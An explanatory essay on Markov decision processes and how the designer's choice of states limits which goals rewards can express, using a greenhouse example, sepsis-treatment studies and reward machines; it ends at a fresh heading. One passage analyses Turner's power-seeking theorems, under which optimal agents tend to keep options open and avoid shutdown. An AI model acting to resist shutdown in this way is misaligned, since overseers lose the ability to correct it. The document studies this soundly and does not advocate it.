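# Who Supplies the States? Markov Decision Processes, Given State Spaces and the Specification of Goals

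## What a Markov decision process takes as given

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice in which each choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. It grew out of work on industrial planning in the 1950s. Today it is the usual starting point of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) improves its choices by trial and error, using a numerical score for each step.

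A designer must first write the model down by listing the situations that can occur, called states, and the actions available in each, and attaching numbers that express what the agent should aim for. The full list of states is the state space. The theory of MDPs covers in great depth how to act well once this list exists, but hardly touches who drew it up, or how. This gap matters most for the goal. Because the numbers attach to states, a designer can ask only for things that the list already records as differences between states. Researchers have relaxed this setup in several ways, for example by hiding the states from the agent or by letting training produce them, each with different consequences for the goal.

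### The parts of the model

A greenhouse with a single bed of soil can illustrate every part of a Markov decision process. The soil is either dry or moist, which gives two states. At each step a controller can water or wait, which gives two actions.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP by six items. The first two are the set of states S, which he describes as the possible configurations of the world, and the set of actions A. The third is the transition function T, which gives, for every state s and action a, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. In the greenhouse, watering always makes the soil moist. If the action is to wait, dry soil stays dry and moist soil dries out with probability 0.5.

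The reward function R assigns a number to each state and action. Here the designer wants moist soil and dislikes wasting water, so the reward is 1 in the moist state and 0 in the dry one, minus 0.2 whenever the controller waters. Abel points out that authors define reward functions over states alone, over states and actions, or, most generally, over a state, an action and the state that follows. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which treats the designer as a separate party from the agent, represents the designer's preferences with a discount factor and the simplest kind of reward function, from states to real numbers. In all of these versions, the inputs come from the same lists of states and actions.

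| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | wait | dry | 0 |
| dry | water | moist | −0.2 |
| moist | wait | moist or dry, probability 0.5 each | 1 |
| moist | water | moist | 0.8 |

The discount factor, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The influential survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) offers three readings of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. On any of these readings, γ is part of the goal. The survey includes a small environment in which the agent's only real choice is among three routes at the start. The states and rewards are fixed, but the best route depends on how future rewards are counted.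 If only the next five steps count, the routes earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With γ = 0.9 they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. The third is best for long-run average reward.

Abel's sixth item is a probability distribution over starting states, which plays no part in what follows.

A decision process is Markov if, given the current state and action, earlier history adds no information about the next state and reward (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) advise reading this condition as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. The state has to carry everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose that moist soil never dried on the first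 day after watering and always dried on the second. The designer would then have to split "moist" into two states, because the next state would depend on when the controller last watered.

The Markov condition requires only that the listed states predict the next listed state and the next reward. The greenhouse model meets it perfectly, even though it doesn't include the plants.

### Value, and the best policy for the greenhouse

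A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state (or a probability to each action, if the agent randomises). The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on. The optimal value V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

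V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The sum weights the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability T(s′ | s, a), and γ discounts the result by one step. The maximum picks the action that makes the whole bracket largest. The equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors. This works because, by the Markov property, only the successor state matters for what comes after.

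To solve the greenhouse, guess a policy and test it. Suppose the controller waters at every step. From moist soil it collects 0.8 and the soil stays moist, so

V(moist) = 0.8 + 0.9 × V(moist), hence 0.1 × V(moist) = 0.8 and V(moist) = 8.

From dry soil it pays 0.2 and finds moist soil at the next step:

V(dry) = −0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.

Waiting once and then watering at every later step is worse than always watering, whichever state the process starts in. In the moist state, waiting earns the full reward of 1 and leads to either state with equal probability, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7) = 7.75, which is less than 8. In the dry state, its value is 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is less than 7. Watering therefore attains the maximum in both states, and the values 8 and 7 satisfy the Bellman equation. Because the discount factor is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so no other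 policy can do better.

The best policy waters soil that is already moist, because watering removes a 0.5 chance that the soil will be dry at the next step. Under this policy, moist soil is worth exactly 1 more than dry soil, so the protection is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, while watering reduces the reward by only 0.2. A policy that waters only dry soil achieves less, about 6.28 from moist soil and 5.45 from dry. With a discount factor below 0.4, the best policy would leave moist soil alone.

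The calculation used only the four rows of the table, so renaming "dry" and "moist" to "state 1" and "state 2" would not change any of the figures.

### What the learner receives

Planning means working out a policy from a complete table. Reinforcement learning is harder because the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards and has to learn about them by trying things, but it does not have to learn what the states are. In *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth begin their description of the learner by saying that it "is given the possible states of the world" and its actions, and that it observes which state it is in at each step.

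Their larger example is a game on a board of 25 squares. Prizes worth 10 points appear in the corners, and monsters appear on certain squares. A first encounter with a monster damages the agent, and a further one takes away 10 points unless the agent has visited a repair station in between. The state has four components: two coordinates, whether the agent is damaged, and where the prize is, if there is one. That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 250 states. At the start, the agent knows only that there are 250 states and four actions. It then learns at each step which state it is in and what reward it got. Visits to the repair station seem pointless until the agent happens to discover that some states are worse to be in than others.

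Poole and Mackworth rightly stress how difficult this is for a learner without the concept of damage. But the learner starts with a set of states that took human judgement to produce. The agent is damaged in 125 of its 250 states and undamaged in the other 125. The designer decided that damage needed its own component and that monsters did not, because seeing a monster gives no information about where the next will appear. The agent is given the distinctions between states and has to learn only what they mean for its score.

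Kaelbling and colleagues use the same arrangement in their formal model, which begins with "a discrete set of environment states". They illustrate it with an imaginary exchange in which the agent hears that it is in state 65 with four possible actions, picks action 2, and hears that it has received a reward of 7 units and is now in state 15. They note that conventional search algorithms can work without a full list of states, whereas reinforcement learning, at least in the discrete cases for which theory then existed, assumes that "the entire state space can be enumerated and stored in memory".

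*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that a physical robot's states and actions are usually continuous. The designer can't list infinitely many states one by one, so they choose coordinates instead, such as joint angles and velocities. That choice limits what a state can describe. If the coordinates are only joint angles and velocities, no two states differ in what the gripper is holding. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that MDPs assume a state that fully describes the environment, and that what counts as a state "depends on the problem".

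### Three things that go by the name of state

Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that they are simplifying when they tell the agent that it is in state 65. Their model includes an input function that determines how the agent perceives the environment's state, and for most of the survey they take that function to be the identity, so the agent perceives the state exactly as it is. This treats as one three things that are distinct in almost any real system.

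Murphy (2024) distinguishes the environment state, the observation and the agent state in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of current methods. The environment state (w) is the condition of the modelled environment, and the environment's next step depends on it. The observation (o) is what the agent receives through its input channel at one step. The agent state (z) is the agent's own summary of its past experience, and it is the only one of the three that the agent's policy takes as input. For example, an agent in a maze may see a door in front of it. If many places in the maze have a similar door, this observation fits several environment states, and the right move may differ between them. A sensible agent state would combine the view of the door with some memory of the route.

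In the greenhouse, the environment state is whether the bed is dry or moist. The observation might be the reading of a moisture probe, which can be wrong. The agent state might be an average of the last three readings. An MDP assumes that these are all the same. Murphy writes this assumption as s = o = w = z and presents it as a simplification of a milder simplification, the partially observable MDP, in which the environment's possible states are still listed but the agent sees the current one only indirectly.

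The equalities are strong, testable claims about a particular application. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), which does not assume an MDP, explains that for an agent that receives only observations, the assumption would require the probability of the next observation to depend only on the latest observation and action. A probe with occasional errors does not meet this requirement. If it reads "dry" just after ten readings of "moist" and ten rounds of watering, the earlier readings are good evidence that the soil is still moist, so they help predict the next reading.

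The three also differ in who produces them. The environment state belongs to the designer's model of the world. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as generally private to the environment, and the agent may do better by constructing its own state from its history of observations, actions and rewards. The designer also chooses the rule for updating this agent state, and *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) allows any rule. A reward function over states, in the greenhouse sense, takes the environment state as its input. This makes no difference when s = o = w = z, but otherwise a goal that the designer wrote over environment states concerns something the agent may never see.

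### Where the list comes from

In the problems for which mathematicians first developed these methods, an analyst chose the states. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, starts from a physical system whose state is fixed by a set of quantities, the "state variables", and from decisions that transform them. The purpose of the whole process is "maximizing some function of the parameters describing the final state", so the goal is defined over chosen variables from the first page. His applications include production lines, the scheduling of patients at a clinic, investment programmes for universities and the stocks of department stores. In each, somebody already understands the problem, and the analyst picks the quantities that matter. One worked example concerns two gold mines and a fragile machine that can dig in only one of them at a time. While the machine still works,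 the state is the amount of gold left in each mine, and the goal is to dig out as much as possible before the machine breaks.

Bellman showed that, given such a description, one can look for a rule that gives the next decision from the current state instead of comparing whole sequences of decisions, which quickly become too numerous. The rule rests on what he named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be the best possible for the state it led to. The optimality equation above is this principle in symbols.

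The name appeared three years later, when Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, analysed a recurrence from an equipment replacement problem at the RAND Corporation. A machine has k possible sources of failure. At each stage the operator can keep producing, inspect one of the sources, or replace parts without inspecting them. Bellman describes the state by k numbers, one for each source, that count the items produced since the operator last examined it. He then assumes that only finitely many states are permissible and numbers them from 1 to M. The counts are relevant to the odds of failure, but they don't directly measure the machine's physical condition. They also cover only the k sources that the analyst listed, so a fault at any other source would have no count. This method works well when the people running a factory know their machine. Early theorists had such applications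 in mind. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, lists maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control.

The formalism reached machine learning later. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Watkins, in 1989, with introducing and popularising the link between MDPs and reinforcement learning. The learner took over the analyst's task of finding a good policy, but in the standard textbook problem the analyst still described the system.

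Designers get their states in a few ways. In a game or a simulation, the program already holds the variables in memory, and the state is a copy of some or all of them. In Abel's small grid world, for example, the state is a pair of coordinates, though one could equally number the eleven free cells. Elsewhere the designer picks the variables by hand. For a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests temperature and other sensor readings, perhaps filtered and delayed, plus symbols for the ingredients and the target chemical. For a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office, the same chapter uses only two states, a high battery and a low one. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can, but the model includes cans only as averages, the expected number found while searching or while waiting. This works because something on the robot can detect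 when it has picked up a can.

Choosing state variables by hand soon becomes unworkable with camera images, so designers use an encoder, a function that turns each image into a much shorter vector and is now usually a neural network. According to Murphy, one advantage of an encoder is that it can encourage the agent to focus on the relevant parts of the signal. Nobody names the variables, but whoever trains the encoder still influences which differences between images the vector preserves.

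Sutton and Barto say that such choices of representation are "at present more art than science", and that their book is mainly about learning how to behave once somebody has made them. That is reasonable for a book about behaviour, but less suited to a designer who has to say what the behaviour is for. A grower who wants healthy plants, but whose model records only whether the soil is dry or moist, can do every calculation above correctly and still not have asked for what she wants. So before asking how well an agent pursues a goal, we need to ask what must be true of the world for the goal to be a function on this list of states.

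## What the choice of states settles before learning begins

A list of states partitions all possible situations, putting each in exactly one group. The greenhouse model puts a moist bed on a warm morning and a moist bed on a cold night in the same group. A controller using this model must treat the two alike, because a policy has only one action, or one set of probabilities for choosing among actions, for each state. With two states and two actions, there are four policies that don't randomise. A third state would raise the number to eight.

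Splitting a state never makes the best available policy worse, since the controller can ignore the new distinction, but it does make that policy harder to find. Each new state comes up less often in the same amount of data, so there is less evidence about what each action does there. When designers merge situations, they usually want to reduce the amount of data needed, but merging can also break the Markov property, and then more data may not help.

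### Merging two kinds of moist soil

Suppose again that watered soil stays moist through one step of waiting and dries on the next. Call it wet just after watering and damp after one step of waiting. Wet and damp soil both earn the reward of 1 that moist soil earned before, watering still costs 0.2, and γ is still 0.9. The best policy waits when the soil is wet and waters when it is damp or dry. Its values satisfy

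V(wet) = 1 + 0.9 × V(damp)

V(damp) = 0.8 + 0.9 × V(wet)

which gives about 9.05 for wet soil and 8.95 for damp soil.

Merging wet and damp into a single state, "moist", makes the process non-Markov, because whether moist soil dries when the controller waits a step depends on whether the controller watered on the step before.

A controller that sees only "moist" and "dry" can't alternate between waiting and watering. Without randomising, its best policy is to water at every step, which has a value of 8 from wet soil. Skipping about 15% of the waterings of moist soil at random raises this to 8.14. In a true MDP, randomising never beats the best fixed rule. It does here because "moist" covers situations that need different actions.

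The merged model has no correct transition probability either. A learner's estimate of the chance that moist soil dries when left alone will depend on who was watering when the data were collected.

| Who produced the data | Estimated chance that moist soil dries if left | Policy that looks best | True value from wet soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gardener who waters only dry soil | 0.5 | water at every step | 8.00 |
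| A gardener who waits on wet soil and waters damp or dry soil | 0 | water only dry soil | 6.41 |

The original greenhouse table also gives 0.5, and could have come from this kind of soil. The other gardener follows the best possible policy and earns 9.05. But a learner who studies her records in terms of "moist" and "dry", however many she keeps, concludes that moist soil never dries, and does worse than a learner who studies her less skilful colleague's records.

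### Can a state space be a matter of fact?

Alex Turner and his coauthors proved the power-seeking theorems, which concern optimal policies in MDPs. Roughly, the theorems identify environments in which most reward functions favour keeping options open, including by avoiding shutdown. Researchers discussing these theorems have argued over whether the choice of states is arbitrary.

For example, suppose an agent can go down from its starting state to a state it can never leave, or right towards three such states. Suppose also that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that γ is so close to 1 that almost all the value comes from where the agent ends up. Each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie to the right, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

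The calculation depends on counting final states. If the state at the bottom were a million states that look alike to us, only 3 in 1,000,003 reward functions would favour going right. In another version of the objection, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, two routes that used to end in the same state now end in different ones, because the blogs differ. The graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. All states then have the same "power" (a measure based on how well an agent can do from a state on average over reward functions), so adding an irrelevant detail seems to remove the incentive to seek power.

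Turner at first accepted that the theorems rest on subjective modelling choices of this kind, but later rejected the idea. A trained agent receives inputs and produces outputs in definite formats. In the video game Pac-Man, the inputs might be game screens and the outputs joystick moves. Turner argues that once these formats are fixed, the rules of the game determine the MDP. Someone who says that "game over" is really an astronomical number of different states is making a false claim about what this agent's inputs distinguish.

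One critic replied that the subjectivity had moved into the choice of interface. Pac-Man could have three states: the starting position, death by the red ghost, and surviving indefinitely. Surviving would then lead to no more final states than dying, and the tendency would disappear. The critic still thought the choice was constrained, since a model needs enough states to support good play but few enough to be usable, and reasonable compromises may mostly agree. Turner granted that no single architecture is right, and claimed only that no subjective choice remains once the architecture and dynamics are given.

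Another critic pressed the blog example, asking how adding a log of the agent's actions could remove a reason to seek power when it changes nothing else in the environment. Turner answered that the log changes the set of possible goals. Most reward functions on the enlarged states depend on what the log contains, and these favour no particular kind of action. The tendency to seek power returns if one keeps the original reward functions, which ignore the log. He also agreed that the state and action representations determine which reward functions one can express.

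This seems right, and accepting it means accepting much of what the critics wanted. To predict an agent that somebody has already built, it makes sense to look at its actual inputs instead of imagining extra states. But a designer who is still deciding whether the input should be a screen, a map or a list of three outcomes has no actual inputs to look at, and the decision settles which goals the agent could have. Turner also states that his argument requires the agent's inputs to have the Markov property. The merged greenhouse doesn't meet this condition. Its encoding is definite, "moist" or "dry", but there is no fact about how often moist soil dries that is independent of how somebody waters it.

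### How people divide up their options

People have no engineer to set their inputs and outputs, and they can divide up a decision in many ways. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that part of what a person values lies in how they divide up their decisions.

Even in tic-tac-toe, the board positions are only one possible set of states. Aronowitz imagines two friends with a long history of games, only one of whom has played tic-tac-toe before. The experienced player might define a state as the board plus the overall score, because people tend to take more risks when they are winning. The beginner might attend to the opponent's wince after a mistake. The two may play differently even if their minds are otherwise the same.

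Aronowitz's central example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha explicitly rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat a different meal. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and that the division between meat and dairy is part of what she cares about, whereas most people would say she has new values and some old habits of thought.

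One objection is that a state space merely reflects values located elsewhere, and Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose an engineer first decides what a hedge-maze robot is for and then picks the states that lead to the best plans, allowing for the computation needed to find them. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their heights, while one that only has to get out can use a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's purpose from its states, but the states add nothing to the purpose the engineer chose.

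She argues that the divisions people make have sources other than their current wants. She cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when the direction of motion changed, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Divisions stored in memory are slow to change, so they can outlast the values that produced them. Since these divisions don't come from a person's current wants and can't be predicted from them, she concludes that the divisions partly constitute what the person values.

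The evidence supports the claim about sources better than the conclusion about values. French speakers don't obviously care more about changes of direction, and Aronowitz says she found no experiment on whether people's past values persist in how they divide up their options. Her example of Hamza relies on fewer philosophical assumptions. Hamza wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He compares single and double glazing and chooses the kind that is slightly safer for birds, but never considers whether the glass has a visible coating, although he knows this matters much more. He chooses badly because his options leave out the coating, not because of a fault in his preferences or beliefs, and a designer can put an agent in the same position.

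The two classic theories of rational choice imply different answers to whether a reasoner with unlimited time and memory would have the same problem. Leonard Savage's theory starts from a set of states and treats an act as a rule that gives an outcome for each state. The probabilities of the states must not depend on what the person does. Because nobody can consider the whole world in full detail, Savage allowed for a "small world", a coarse set of states that covers only the decision at hand. The choice of small world can change which act the theory recommends.

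In the original greenhouse, moist soil dries with probability 0.5 if the controller waits. The controller scores 1 if the soil is moist tomorrow and loses 0.2 for watering. If the states are "moist tomorrow" and "dry tomorrow", watering scores 0.2 less than waiting in each state, so waiting is better whatever the probabilities. If the states are instead "would stay moist if left alone" and "would dry if left alone", with probability 0.5 each, watering is better because it scores 0.8 in both, while waiting scores 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. Only the second set meets Savage's condition, because watering affects whether the soil is moist tomorrow but not whether it would dry if left alone. The person has to choose suitable states before they can use the theory to make a good decision.

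Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the conflict by using the probability of each possibility given the act:

Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × Des(A and Cᵢ)

Des stands for desirability, A is the act and the Cᵢ are the cells of any partition. Watering makes moist soil certain, so both sets of states now give 0.8 for watering and 0.5 for waiting. Because the choice of partition doesn't change the result, philosophers call the theory partition invariant. But the formula assumes that the agent already has probabilities and desirabilities for the finer possibilities, and an agent whose model contains only "moist" and "dry" has none. Aronowitz therefore restricts her argument to agents with limited computing power, which include people and every reinforcement learning system.

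### The same patients in different states

The treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening failure of organs in response to infection, is a practical test of how much the partition matters. Doctors in intensive care must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The best-known attempt to learn these decisions from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

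The team took 17,083 intensive care admissions from the MIMIC-III database and recorded 48 variables for each patient in four-hour blocks. The k-means clustering algorithm then grouped blocks with similar values into 750 clusters, which were the states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 actions. The reward was positive if the patient survived for 90 days and negative otherwise.

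Komorowski and colleagues knew that the clustering mattered, so they built 500 models from 500 different clusterings and kept the one with the best statistically guaranteed performance on held-out patients. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of its policy at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, while the model recommended them 30% of the time. These results come from old records, and no patient in the study was treated on the model's advice.

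*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested how far such recommendations depend on the clusters. The researchers used 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database and sorted their measurements into 100 clusters. K-means starts from random positions, so repeating it gives somewhat different clusters. The researchers ran it four more times, changing only the random start, and learned a new policy each time. The new policies agreed with the original one on treatment in only 26% of cases, give or take 5 points. With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

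Low agreement means that a doctor who asked for advice about one patient would usually get a different answer after a rerun, with no medical reason to prefer the new one. Patients might still fare about the same, because several doses might be about equally good.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns that the choice of states also affects estimates of which policy saves more lives. The usual method gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done, and it measures this resemblance by comparing the probabilities of treatments in each state. The paper therefore recommends examining the states themselves. Gottesman and colleagues suggest asking clinicians whether anything important is missing. No statistical test can show that the records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

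In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) found that treatment history clearly belonged in the state. They trained a neural network on data from 7,956 sepsis patients, with and without the total doses each patient had already received. Leaving out these totals raised the recommended doses of vasopressors by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and of fluids by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. Without them, the network recommended vasopressors at every time point, which is plainly harmful.

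They offer a convincing explanation. Too much treatment can do damage that doesn't show up quickly in the measurements. Doctors are less likely to give more treatment to patients who have already had a lot, and these patients also tend to do worse. If the state omits past treatment, the cases where doctors withhold treatment include many of these patients, so further treatment looks better than it is. The merged greenhouse has the same fault, because its state omits the time since the last watering. That omission could lead to too little watering, whereas the one in the hospital data led to too much treatment.

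Other results in the study are harder to interpret. Changing the time step from one hour to four made non-zero vasopressor doses 40% more frequent. When a different type of network summarised the patient's history, the longer step mainly increased high doses of fluid instead. Rerunning the same setup with new random starting weights also produced different policies with similar estimated values, so some of the instability comes from the learning method rather than the states.

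The time step is part of the partition, because the model treats everything that happens within one step as a single event. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They used the same training procedure throughout and adjusted the dose levels to the length of the step. They also translated actions between step sizes so that they could test every policy on the same data.

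The estimated differences were mostly modest. In the more reliable of the two training setups, with all policies tested on four-hour data, the values ranged from 94.4 to 94.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 94.1 for the doctors. Only 5.9% of these patients died, so there was little room for improvement. The recommended doses still differed substantially from what the doctors gave. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall in that setup, but the other setup showed no such pattern. There is no special reason to think that the four-hour step, which most earlier studies took from the AI Clinician, is the right one, but these results don't show that it causes many deaths.

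*Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, 2025) reports a larger effect. It replaced clusters with states that a neural network computes from irregular measurements. The learned policy had an estimated return above 0.9 when the network's training was stable and its states tracked standard scores of how ill a patient is, but about 0 when training was unstable.

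Together these studies provide strong evidence that how states are constructed changes what a system recommends. They provide much less evidence about which construction is best for patients, because every comparison relies on estimates from records of doctors' past decisions.

### Letting the designer revise the list

If nobody can be sure of the right distinctions in advance, a designer might start with a few and add more when the agent does badly. Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm for systems such as a tutoring program that records only whether a student solved a problem. Two students with the same answers may need different exercises because one of them is frustrated. The program has no data on frustration, but it can detect that no single next exercise works well after those answers,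 and prompt the designer for another feature. The designer might then add a webcam to detect frustration.

The algorithm tests each observation as if it covered two different situations. It estimates statistically from past data which occasions belonged to which situation, and how well the best policy would do if the agent could tell the two apart. The observation's score is the estimated gain in value multiplied by a measure of how much the policy would change. If the highest score passes a threshold, the algorithm proposes splitting that observation in two, and presents the proposal to the designer. It doesn't assume that the current observations are Markov, since the reason for splitting them is that they may not be.

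In a small maze, a robot had to reach a piece of cheese, but one observation covered places at the centre and on the left that required different moves. The algorithm proposed splitting that observation, and found the best route in fewer attempts than a competing method that works from the agent's history. Keramati and Brunskill also tested the algorithm on a standard problem in which a car must climb a hill. In both cases they simulated the designer with a program that had access to the true states. A real designer would have to work out what the two halves of an observation have in common, and then find a sensor that can tell them apart.

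The method also needs a reward that already measures the right thing, since it proposes only splits that are expected to increase reward. In the greenhouse, it could reveal that "moist" covers both wet and damp soil, because the distinction is worth up to one point of value. If the reward depends only on moisture and watering, and the plants don't affect how fast the soil dries, the algorithm would never prompt the designer to distinguish healthy plants from dying ones.

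## Writing a goal as a reward over the given states

The 1 beside "moist" in the greenhouse table represents the goal of moist soil only because the designer has already decided which real situations count as moist, perhaps by choosing a threshold for the probe. Writing a reward therefore means assigning a number to a state whose meaning is already fixed.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice must decide what the task is, and then find a reward function that conveys it to Bob, a learning agent that maximises reward. She may know far more about the task than Bob can represent or perceive. They write that rewards over states can capture how good things are at each moment, "given an appropriate way to describe states of affairs". Their analysis assumes such a description, because Alice receives an environment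 whose states and actions are already fixed.

Alice's goal may depend on earlier events, which the present state may not record, or on something that no state records. Giving the model a memory solves the first problem but not the second.

### Goals that depend on other choices

One way to define a task is to list the policies that Alice would accept. Abel and colleagues count a reward function as expressing the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. They consider only deterministic policies.

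Suppose an environment has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a and b, and the agent keeps visiting both states whatever it does. The task is to choose different actions in the two states.

| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | no |
| a | b | yes |
| b | a | yes |
| b | b | no |

No reward function on these states expresses this task. Suppose one made both acceptable policies optimal. By the Bellman equation, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest value in every state it visits. One acceptable policy takes a in s₀ and the other takes b, so both actions have the highest value there. The same reasoning applies in s₁. The policy that takes a in both states and the policy that takes b in both are therefore also optimal, although both are unacceptable. Changing γ or the transition probabilities doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on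 their values.

Letting the acceptable policies have different values, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one, doesn't help either. Suppose "a in s₀, b in s₁" were optimal and "b in s₀, a in s₁" were slightly worse. A policy that isn't optimal can always be improved by changing its action in a single state. Changing the second policy's action in either state produces an unacceptable policy, so some unacceptable policy would have a higher value than an acceptable one. Some other tasks become expressible under this looser standard. If Alice accepts everything except b in both states, she can give a slightly smaller reward for b than for a.

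A more natural task of this kind is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is a pair of coordinates, any reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes it optimal to go north from one square and east from the next.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact rule for which sets of policies can be the optimal set. There must be a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains every policy that keeps to the lists and no others. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest then makes exactly those policies optimal. A reward can therefore make any one policy that doesn't randomise the only optimal policy, but it can't do so for "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability".

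To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting they tried, some of the 200 sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies within a set became less alike. Real designers don't choose tasks at random, so these results don't show how often they will have the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It takes the states as given, so it can't identify which extra state would have helped Alice.

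She also needs to know which environment Bob will work in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a reward function that expresses it in each of two environments with the same states and actions, even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

Part of the difficulty comes from using only one number per step. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. But the components are still functions of the same states, so they can't distinguish between situations represented by the same state.

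### Adding a memory

The more common fix is to enlarge the state. For the two-state task, the enlarged state includes a memory with three settings: "no choice yet", "a goes with s₀" and "b goes with s₀". The agent's first action sets the memory. A later action that breaks the pairing earns a reward of −1, and every other action earns 0.

Each state now consists of an original state and a memory setting. In the state made up of s₁ and "a goes with s₀", for example, b is the only action without a penalty. The agent can still choose any optimal action in each state, regardless of its choices in the others. But s₁ now appears once for each memory setting, so whichever optimal actions the agent combines, it keeps to the pairing of actions and states it started with.

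*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) turned this repair into a general method. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It has a set of memory states U, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a rule that sets the reward in each one.

In the main example, an agent moves around a grid. It should collect coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The machine starts in memory state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the task ends. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward. The agent's coordinates alone can't express this goal, because arriving at the office should earn 1 with coffee and 0 without it. The reward is Markov again over pairs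 of a grid position and a memory state, so standard algorithms apply.

A reward machine has a finite memory and can't count without limit, so it can't express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a square. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes versions that add counters or a stack. With two or more counters, such a machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can. An ordinary reward machine also gives fixed rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends it to rewards that vary at random.

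These machines all rely on a labelling function to detect coffee. The function takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the events that have just occurred. The designer normally supplies both the list of events and the function. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) calls the function "symbol grounding", because it connects a symbol such as "coffee" to the environment states in which it applies. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) does not need a supplied list of events, because its method learns from data which hidden triggers change the reward. The method infers these triggers from rewards the agent already receives, so it still needs a correct source of reward.

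With memory, a goal can therefore depend on any difference between two sequences of listed states and actions, provided the machine is powerful enough. But no machine can distinguish two courses of events that pass through the same sequence of listed states and actions.

### Goals about something that is not on the list

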